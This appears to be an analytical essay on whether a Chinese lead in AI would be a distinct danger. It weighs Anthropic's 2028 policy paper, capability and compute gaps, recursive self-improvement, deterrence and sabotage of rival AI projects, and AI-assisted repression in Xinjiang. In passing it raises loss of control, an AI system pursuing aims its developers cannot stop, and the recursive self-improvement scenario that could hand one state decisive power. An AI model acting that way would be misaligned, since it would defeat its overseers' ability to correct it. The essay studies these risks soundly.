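# A Chinese lead in AI: whether it would be a distinct danger, and how ideological framing shapes national policy

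## What does it mean to say that China must not lead in AI?

Many American officials and AI companies hold that China must not lead in artificial intelligence (AI) because its government is authoritarian. This view affects which computer chips American firms may sell to Chinese buyers, how strictly Washington regulates its own developers, and whether those developers can risk slowing down. It combines an ordinary rivalry between two states, which would probably exist whatever their governments, with a contest between political systems. The idea of such a contest has its own history in Washington.

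The fullest recent statement of the view is *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026 by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The paper ranks a lead by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "among the greatest threats to a successful transition" to a world with very powerful AI.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

The argument starts from compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that developers use to train and run AI models. Companies in the United States and allied countries make the best chips and the machines that produce them. American export controls legally limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and keep much of this technology out of the country. Anthropic credits the controls with holding back Chinese labs that have excellent researchers, cheap electricity and plenty of data.

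Yet Chinese models trail the frontier models, the most capable at a given time, by only months. Anthropic offers two explanations. The first is that Chinese labs still get American chips, by smuggling them or by renting them in data centres abroad. The second is distillation, in which a lab sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and tasks, then trains its own model on the answers to copy the stronger model's abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall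 behind*.

Anthropic then describes two versions of 2028, the year by which it expects transformative AI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at or above expert level. In the good version, Washington has closed the loopholes, and American models have a growing lead of 12 to 24 months. When an American lab makes a large advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set rules. American AI runs much of the world economy, and Beijing has reasons to bargain.

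In the bad scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese state has deployed them faster in the economy and the army. Military hackers have gained further access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba data centres running cheap, adequate models take a growing share of the world market, especially in poorer countries.

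China does not lead in that second scenario, at least not in models. Anthropic writes in its introduction of Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself they do not reach parity. The company's aim is therefore more demanding than the slogan, because it also requires that China not be close.

The word "lead" also needs a qualifier. Anthropic divides the contest into four fronts:

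- intelligence, or who develops the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, or who puts AI to use most effectively in business and government;
- global distribution, or whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on;
- resilience, or who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval.

It considers intelligence the most important because better models help to win customers, but it accepts that a country slightly behind on models could come out ahead by using them more widely. It also expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line.

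Anthropic has money at stake because it sells access to Claude in competition with Chinese labs whose models cost less and are often free to download. The policies it recommends (tighter chip controls, penalties for distillation, government help for American AI exports) would weaken those competitors or enlarge its own market. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), a Bloomberg report from October, describes cheap Chinese models gaining users just as Anthropic and OpenAI seek trillion-dollar valuations in stock market debuts. The timing of the May paper was also political. The Decoder points out that it appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. Anthropic may still be right, but its interests are a reason to look for figures from other sources, and there are plenty on the size of the gap.

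### Four claims in one

"China must not lead" contains at least four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The first is that a lead in AI brings lasting power. At the extreme, the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no rival could resist it. The usual proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that a small head start grows. Anthropic relies on a version of this when it argues that more compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, which widen the lead. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts that either country will get that far ahead for long. He argues that Chinese labs follow too closely, and that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, though many of the bomb's developers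 expected it to endure.

Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance for repression in Xinjiang. Anthropic worries that powerful AI would remove an old limit on authoritarian rule, its dependence on human enforcers. Even if that is correct, it may have little to do with whether China leads, because a government can watch its own citizens with models that are six months behind the best, and probably with much older ones. A lead matters more when the state uses these tools against other countries, whose defenders may have better or worse models.

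Another claim is that Chinese AI would be less safe. This covers both misuse, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and government did not choose and cannot stop. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any results of safety evaluations. It also objects to their practice of releasing capable open-weight models. Developers of such models publish the parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run or alter the model and remove its safeguards. These company practices could change without a change of regime, and they matter whether or not the company is in the lead.

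Last, a close race may make everyone less careful. Labs on both sides feel pressure to release sooner and test less, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This risk depends on the size of the gap, not on who is ahead, so a two-year Chinese lead would, in principle, give the leader as much room for caution as a two-year American one. The claim therefore supports an American lead only when combined with one of the others.

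A Chinese lead in AI is a *distinct* danger only if it would be worse than a lead of the same size in other hands, which in practice means American hands. Dangers that any leader would bring don't count. In Anthropic's example, if a Chinese lab had been the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together by itself, the CCP would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure. But some government always has first access, so the example supports a distinct danger only if the two governments would use the model differently, or if courts, voters or the press would restrain one and not the other. Similarly, loss of control counts only to the extent that Chinese developers are more likely to cause it.

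Anthropic gives evidence for the Chinese half of this comparison, but for the American half it mostly states the principle that elected governments should carry the responsibility. It says it is concerned about any powerful authoritarian state with frontier AI, and that it singles out China because no other country except the United States has comparable labs. Drexel wants Washington to curb American companies' dealings with China, but he thinks American AI may erode American values more than it supports them. He also says American companies were indispensable in building China's surveillance system. In his view, a technology does not simply inherit the values of the country that invents it, which weakens the inference that AI will be democratic if democracies lead.

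### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier of that index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI's average for 2026 is for a slightly different comparison, between open-weight and closed models. Since January, the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 index points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is a proxy for China's lag because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. It may overstate that lag, since some Chinese labs now keep their best models closed. But Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to the tests, which would make the real gap wider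 than the index suggests.

Direct estimates from the second half of the year mostly put Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that worries about AI risk. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) released in June, and judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Z.ai made a bolder claim, placing the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Chinese models can lag further in specialised skills. In a joint American and British assessment, Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest American models on cyber tasks, according to *United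 States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation of public figures on an investors' website.

The true gap may be larger than the gap between release dates. American labs often hold their strongest models back for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, adds about two months to the American lead. A journalist at Tom's Hardware projects that the gap will reach as much as nine months, because the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese customers and American labs have made distillation harder.

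Leaderboards give a different impression. The figures below come from the August article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, The Business Times, Tom's Hardware, and The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford University's AI Index.

| Leaderboard | Date (2026) | American model | Chinese model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (people vote between two answers) | March | Claude Opus 4.6: 1,503 | ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview: 1,464 | 39 points, or 2.7 per cent |
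| Artificial Analysis index, older version | August | Claude Opus 5: 63 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: 60 | 3 points |
| LiveBench | September | Anthropic's best: 83.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 81.1 | about 3 per cent |
| Artificial Analysis index, revised | November | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 points |

On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models looked nearly level with American ones in September and far behind in November. Some of that change is real, since American labs released stronger models in between, but some comes from new tests on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware does not separate the two effects.

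The percentages deserve little weight. Arena scores work like chess ratings, where the zero point is arbitrary. A 39-point margin means that the leader wins about 56 per cent of head-to-head votes, a modest edge that the 2.7 per cent figure does not describe. The often repeated claim that the gap collapsed to 2.7 per cent also compares this figure with 2023 gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on quite different benchmarks. On LiveBench, only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, even as the gap at the top shrank. A lag in months is easier to interpret, but when progress is fast, six months is a large difference in capability.

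The gap in compute is much wider. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, the institute reasons from how capabilities have grown with compute in the past that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens that lead by roughly six and a half months. The evidence for the effect of distillation is scarce and consists partly of DeepSeek's own experiments.

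Still, the estimate offers a rough check on Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead. A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If the United States could stop distillation completely, its lead would reach the bottom of that range. A 24-month lead would require roughly 170 times China's compute, unless recursive self-improvement also widened the lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that the American AI sector would have about 11 times the compute of China's if controls tighten.

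China's own chips will not close this gap soon. In November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Chinese site has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028. Memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects the compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte to rise from nearly three times Huawei's figure to nine times over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

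The United States is also ahead in investment and revenue. Goldman Sachs projected 2026 capital spending of about $764 billion for the big American cloud companies and $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts, Heffernan reports. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though Chinese state funds make that comparison unreliable. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute than MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

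### Where China is ahead

China's clearest lead is in open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro held the top position in November, and Chinese models often process the most text on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many competing models. However, Tom's Hardware reports that a small American open-weight model has just matched Alibaba's on the Artificial Analysis index, and Anthropic says that businesses adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed ones. China also has more competitors near the top. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier labs with a changing group of dozens in China.

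Electricity is the other advantage people cite most. China generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that industry consumes almost two-thirds of it and that power cannot make up for missing chips. This seems right for the next few years, while chips remain the bottleneck. The objection would matter less if Chinese factories learned to make good chips in quantity. Heffernan writes that China also installs more industrial robots and receives most of the world's AI patents. The robots are especially relevant to adoption, where a country can gain a great deal from models that are good but not the best.

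The evidence on AI talent is mixed. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and according to 80,000 Hours a growing number stay there to work. But according to figures Qian cites, of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

Of the four fronts Anthropic names, the United States leads on intelligence by somewhat more than half a year, while China has real strengths in distribution and adoption. Anthropic says little about the fourth, resilience. It is even less clear how much of a lead would be enough. When Qian asked people in Washington, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies on offer implied that a larger lead is always better. With four fronts to compare, China will nearly always look uncomfortably close on at least one.

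## Could a lead in AI give one country lasting power over the others?

The case for treating a Chinese lead as a danger is urgent because of the claim that a lead brings lasting power. The United States could recover from a Chinese lead if a country that falls behind can catch up within a year or two. But if the gap only grows, whichever country is ahead at the critical moment could dictate terms to all the others indefinitely.

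The usual version of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He says a project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are large enough for it to dominate the world completely. He thought the outcome would depend on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, relative to the gap between competitors. If the transition takes days or weeks, the front-runner probably finishes before anyone else starts, but if it takes decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none can dominate. Either outcome is possible if the transition takes an intermediate length of time.

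Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). If AI began to improve itself rapidly, he wrote, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from much better ones. He expected the resulting military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes both passages in its account of people who expect one winner. Aschenbrenner's essays are now two years old, but the argument has barely changed:

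1. One country's labs have better models than anyone else's.
2. Those models do much of the work of building the next ones, so the lead widens.
3. Better AI also speeds up research on weapons, chips and biotechnology.
4. The state puts the results to use before its rivals can match them.
5. The rivals can no longer resist or recover.

Anthropic agrees with most steps in this argument. It expects a lead in frontier AI to bring a widening lead in every technology that matters for national security. It also says that when a model gains a new capability, such as coordinating drone swarms, the regime that controls the model can field that capability in "weeks, not years". Anthropic does not assert the last step, since it describes the contest as having no finish line.

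Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei moves from a lead to domination without saying which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long.

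### What a lead is worth

Recent measurements show why people who expect fast AI progress worry about small gaps. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that this length has recently doubled roughly every four months. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

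If both countries improve at the same rate, the leader's AI can complete tasks 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times as long as the follower's can.

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6.5 months (about the current American lead) | 3.1 times | 1.9 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 10.8 times |

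If the leader's best model can complete 16-hour tasks, the best model of a rival 12 months behind can complete two-hour tasks at the faster pace of progress, or nearly five-hour tasks at the slower pace.

Task length does not directly measure a country's power, though. METR's tasks come mostly from software, where it is easy to check whether the work succeeded, and a success rate of one half is far too low for most military uses. A model that can handle tasks eight times longer also does not do eight times as much work. The gap matters a great deal for a ten-hour job that nobody can split into shorter pieces, because only the leader can automate it, but it makes no difference for a one-hour job that both countries' models can do. A country's power also depends on how many copies of a model it can run and what it can build with the results.

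The table also assumes that the lead stays the same. With equal doubling times, a 12-month lead at the faster pace gives a factor of 8 both this year and in five years. For the leader to pull away, progress has to speed up. If the doubling time fell to one month and the rival was still six and a half months behind, the factor would be about 90 instead of 3. Whether that could happen depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

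### Does the feedback loop sustain itself?

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that AI would soon do large parts of the research at American labs, and that each lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. But more researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas can become harder to find and researchers need chips to test them.

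The most careful estimate comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. These nine economists ask when a "self-sustaining acceleration" would occur, meaning that AI systems alone are enough to make progress speed up, without any growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their simplest calibrated model, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

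**return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1**

The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a lab needs less compute to reach the same capability. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this quantity is about 1. The third quantity is about 6.5, which the economists infer from how scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rise with compute. For the product of all three to exceed 1, the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

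The economists put the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is roughly what 9 per cent per point compounds to over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers probably overestimate the benefit. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

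On these numbers, the loop helps a leader but does not run away. But the threshold is uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while a newer estimate that the economists also list is tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. This probably lowers the threshold too much, because research effort has also grown faster. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

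The gain per point also seems to be rising. In a note on an earlier version of the work, two economists at METR (2026) called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop that crossed the threshold might stall. AI may improve some parts of model training quickly while other parts limit overall progress. For instance, if a piece of software already uses half of a chip's potential, research can at most double its efficiency. The gains could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can easily check, such as coding and mathematics, than across the whole economy. A country could then have superb mathematical AI but only modest improvements in military planning.

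Chips are a more specific bottleneck. One study that the economists cite finds that training algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones, so the labs with the most compute benefit most. The United States has many times more compute than China. While that lasts, the mechanism most likely to produce a runaway lead favours America. To gain such a lead, China would need either far more chips or a way to run the loop with far fewer. That supports Anthropic's case for export controls, but it also means a runaway Chinese lead depends largely on those controls failing.

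### From the model to the army

Anthropic's "weeks, not years" is a claim about diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first use into an economy or an army. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes it in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a May issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He points out that Anthropic's source discusses the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He considers much of the talk about AI in drones there hype.

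Ding's main evidence is historical. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examined more than ten general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, are used throughout an economy. All of them took a long time to have broad effects. Electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through dramatic new weapons. If AI follows this pattern, a country that invents something a year early gains little unless it is also good at spreading its use.

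Ding doubts that China is good at spreading new technology through its economy and military. Chinese companies adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong domestic providers, and he finds that China's military uses civilian technology less efficiently than the American military does. This counts against Anthropic's second scenario, which relies on faster Chinese adoption.

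Unlike electricity, AI systems that improve quickly might help with their own adoption by writing the software, redesigning the procedures and training the staff, which would remove much of the delay. A reader commenting on Ding's article similarly objected that Ding barely considers the possibility of very rapid progress.

Ding concedes that AI research done by AI could speed up diffusion. But he describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. They had to redefine their jobs, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work. An army would find such changes much harder.

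Ding's precedent fits some uses of AI better than others. An army must buy drones, train crews and arrange supplies before it can coordinate drone swarms, whereas finding flaws in software takes a model, a server and permission to use them. According to Anthropic, early access to Claude Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. "Weeks" therefore seems about right for cyber operations, although the developers were using the model for defence.

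Most organisations are much slower to adopt AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. An entire army or economy may not need decades to adopt AI, but an estimate of weeks is not credible.

### Nuclear weapons, factories and theft

A country cannot impose its will on a rival that can still destroy its cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) therefore argues that a country would have to be able to defeat nuclear retaliation to gain a decisive military advantage. The paper argues that this advantage would also require a sudden jump in AI capability, since rivals could keep rough parity if AI improved gradually.

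To defeat nuclear retaliation, a state would have to find nearly all of its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, shoot down whatever they fired, or disable the systems that give the order. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might manage this, for example with advanced missile defences or devastating cyberweapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect that nuclear powers could protect their weapons well enough to survive an AI-assisted first strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that advanced AI might make nuclear weapons more survivable in some respects.

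Even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), so an attacker's AI could find new weaknesses faster than the defender could fix them. The paper considers it safer to prepare many different ways of striking back. But the attacker would also need years to build missile defences and sensors in large numbers, and it could not rehearse an attack in which missing a few warheads would be catastrophic for it.

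Deterrence therefore looks likely to survive a lead of months, and perhaps of a year or two. But it protects a country only from conquest and the most extreme coercion. North Korea's nuclear weapons discourage an invasion without making the country rich or influential. A nuclear power that fell far behind in AI could still lose markets, allies and secrets.

Factories matter for similar reasons. Bauschard points out that a better model does not mine minerals, make components or move drones to a battlefield. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If that view is right, only a very large and sudden lead in AI would outweigh a lead in production.

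The need for industrial capacity would limit a Chinese lead less than an American one, however. Amodei argued in 2025 that even at parity in AI, China could use its large industrial base to take a commanding lead. ChinAI rejects this argument because of China's poor record of spreading new technology through its economy. Even so, China's factories would make a given lead more useful to it than to a country that cannot build what its AI designs. They also give China power that does not depend on a lead in AI.

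A lead in models is also unusually easy to steal. A trained model's parameters fit in files, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely take an American model if it wanted to. Soviet spies helped end America's nuclear monopoly by obtaining the bomb's design, but the Soviet Union still had to build an industry before it could copy the bomb. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can reproduce some of a model's abilities without a break-in. The thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, so theft shortens a lead in models more than a lead in computing power.

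A Chinese lead would be vulnerable to the same methods. It would be especially short if Chinese labs kept releasing the weights of their best models, because American companies could download them the same day. To keep a lead, China would have to stop these releases.

### Sabotage by a threatened rival

The rival might not wait to be overtaken. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any state's attempt to dominate through AI would provoke others to sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a company that supplied AI developers with training data. They compare a country that alone possesses superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. (The Spanish also had local allies and smallpox on their side, which weakens the comparison.)

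"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff between states that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In this standoff, a state that sees a rival nearing an overwhelming advantage cannot trust the rival's promises about how it will use that advantage. It therefore threatens to disrupt the rival's project and, if necessary, does so with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Because every state expects this response, none tries to gain such an advantage.

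Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat is practical because frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily and chips from a fragile supply chain, and because the labs developing it have poor security. They propose as the trigger an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems carry out AI research without human help.

Wildeford and Delaney reply that the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work are mostly missing:

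- A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it is unclear which step should provoke an attack.
- Research can move to hidden or scattered sites, and the victim can rebuild a destroyed data centre.
- The threat may not be believable. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

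Other critics focus on whether states can monitor each other. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* doubts that rivals can reliably judge each other's progress from chips and data centres. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that worries about AI causing human extinction, accepts the basic picture of the rivalry but finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor as proposed. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute with a long history of work on nuclear strategy, argued that a state would lose about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and risk sabotage.

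Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds. They say that MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, so the saboteur does not need to survive a first strike or know who attacked whom. They add that red lines can deter even when somewhat vague, as those against attacks on the American power grid do. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act.

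Slow recursive self-improvement makes sabotage more feasible, but it also gives a rival more time to catch up by ordinary means. The danger of a sudden, irreversible lead is greatest when the recursion is fast, and sabotage is then least likely to come in time.

States may also fail to take the threat seriously. Fear of a rival's growing power has caused preventive wars before, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government also seems unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Such complacency lowers the risk of war but makes it easier for the leading country to extend its lead unopposed.

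*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reports that one researcher, Coates, concluded that sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely, for technical reasons, to give a country a decisive advantage. The paper still looks for ways Washington could convince its adversaries that it would not trample them, because even a mistaken fear of such an advantage could start a war.

In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry and its surroundings more resilient, so that an attack achieves less. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint. Both approaches assume that a country can fall behind for a time without losing everything.

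### When a lead would be decisive, temporary or minor

A lead would be decisive if several conditions were met together. The feedback loop would have to turn a gap of months into an enormous difference in ability, and the gains would have to extend well beyond code and mathematics. The state would have to use them before others caught up, avoid theft and sabotage, and defeat nuclear retaliation. A system far beyond human ability could help its owner meet all of these conditions at once, so multiplying a modest probability for each would understate the chance of a decisive lead. That chance therefore depends almost entirely on the feedback loop, which the best current estimate places below the threshold, with a wide margin of error.

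If AI speeds up research without setting off runaway progress, a lead is valuable but temporary. For perhaps six months to two years, the leader can do things others cannot, above all in cyber operations, where it can act almost immediately. Some of what it gains could outlast the lead, such as access to foreign networks or long contracts for data centres abroad. The leader could also waste the opportunity. A July 2026 RAND analysis finds that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and disruption that follow.

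A lead in AI is minor if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did and slightly older models are good enough for most purposes. National power would then depend on factories, energy and competent institutions, and having the best model a few months early would matter mainly to the companies that sell it.

Over the next few years, a Chinese lead in AI models, if one occurred at all, would most likely be temporary or minor, because China lacks the compute that a runaway loop of AI improving AI would probably need. That judgement would change if China obtained chips on the scale that the United States has, or if AI research came to need far less compute than it does now.

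## Would the Chinese government use a lead to extend repression?

Even a brief Chinese lead could do lasting harm if the government used it to tighten control at home or to help other rulers do the same. Anthropic expects both, and its argument starts with the role of police officers and soldiers in repression.

A government that wants to watch, arrest and sometimes shoot its own citizens needs many people to do it. Paying them is expensive, so the state can watch only part of the population closely. They can also refuse orders. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced him and the army went in anyway. In Romania that December, the army changed sides and the government fell within days. Anthropic fears that powerful AI would end governments' dependence on people to carry out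 repression.

AI could more plausibly do some parts of an enforcer's job than others. Software can already pick a face out of a crowd, and a language model could read a city's messages and judge which ones matter, work that used to take trained officers. A regime with excellent AI would still need people to make arrests, at least until robots can do it, but it might need fewer of them and could choose the most loyal. It would also depend on the engineers who run the systems, though a few thousand engineers are easier to watch and reward than a few million police.

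### Surveillance in Xinjiang

The best-known example of AI-assisted repression is Xinjiang, the region where China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims since 2017. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that connected police there to a central database. Officers typed in much of the information. The system flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door, and it sent officers to investigate. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists later published a leaked bulletin reporting that, in one week of June 2017, the system flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang and the authorities sent more than 15,000 people to what they called education and training.

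This software was crude by today's standards, mostly databases and simple rules. Anthropic may be right that it allowed repression at a scale that humans alone could not have achieved. But the regional government was also hiring many police at the time, so the software in Xinjiang supplemented human enforcers rather than replacing them.

The effect of frontier models on such surveillance can still only be forecast. Anthropic expects them to make it cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated. There are early signs of official interest. In October 2025 OpenAI, which competes with Chinese labs, reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. Some had asked ChatGPT, an American model, to help plan tools for monitoring social media, and one wanted a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs. These users wanted help with plans and documents,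 so the report is evidence of intent more than of a working system.

### Does facial recognition prevent protest?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helps Chinese police control unrest. They compared news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with facial-recognition companies. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that covered at least 30 million people.

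When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To avoid this problem, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. They identified the weather conditions under which protests were most likely, especially when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether those conditions led to fewer protests where police already had more AI.

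A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. When police had bought AI and cameras together, the reduction was half or more. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects richer or better-run local governments.

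The estimate of a quarter is fairly uncertain. In two of the four versions of the analysis, a result this strong would appear by chance more than 5 per cent of the time if AI had no effect. The estimates for AI combined with cameras are firmer. Purchases of police AI, unlike the weather, are also not random, so places with more of it could have policed protest more effectively in some other way. The economists checked one such difference, the number of police hired, and accounting for it barely changed the result.

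Beraja and colleagues also found some direct support for the human-enforcer argument. A year after a police department bought AI, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of its recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This change in staffing is modest and falls far short of a police force that can do without people. The economists say they are not claiming that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

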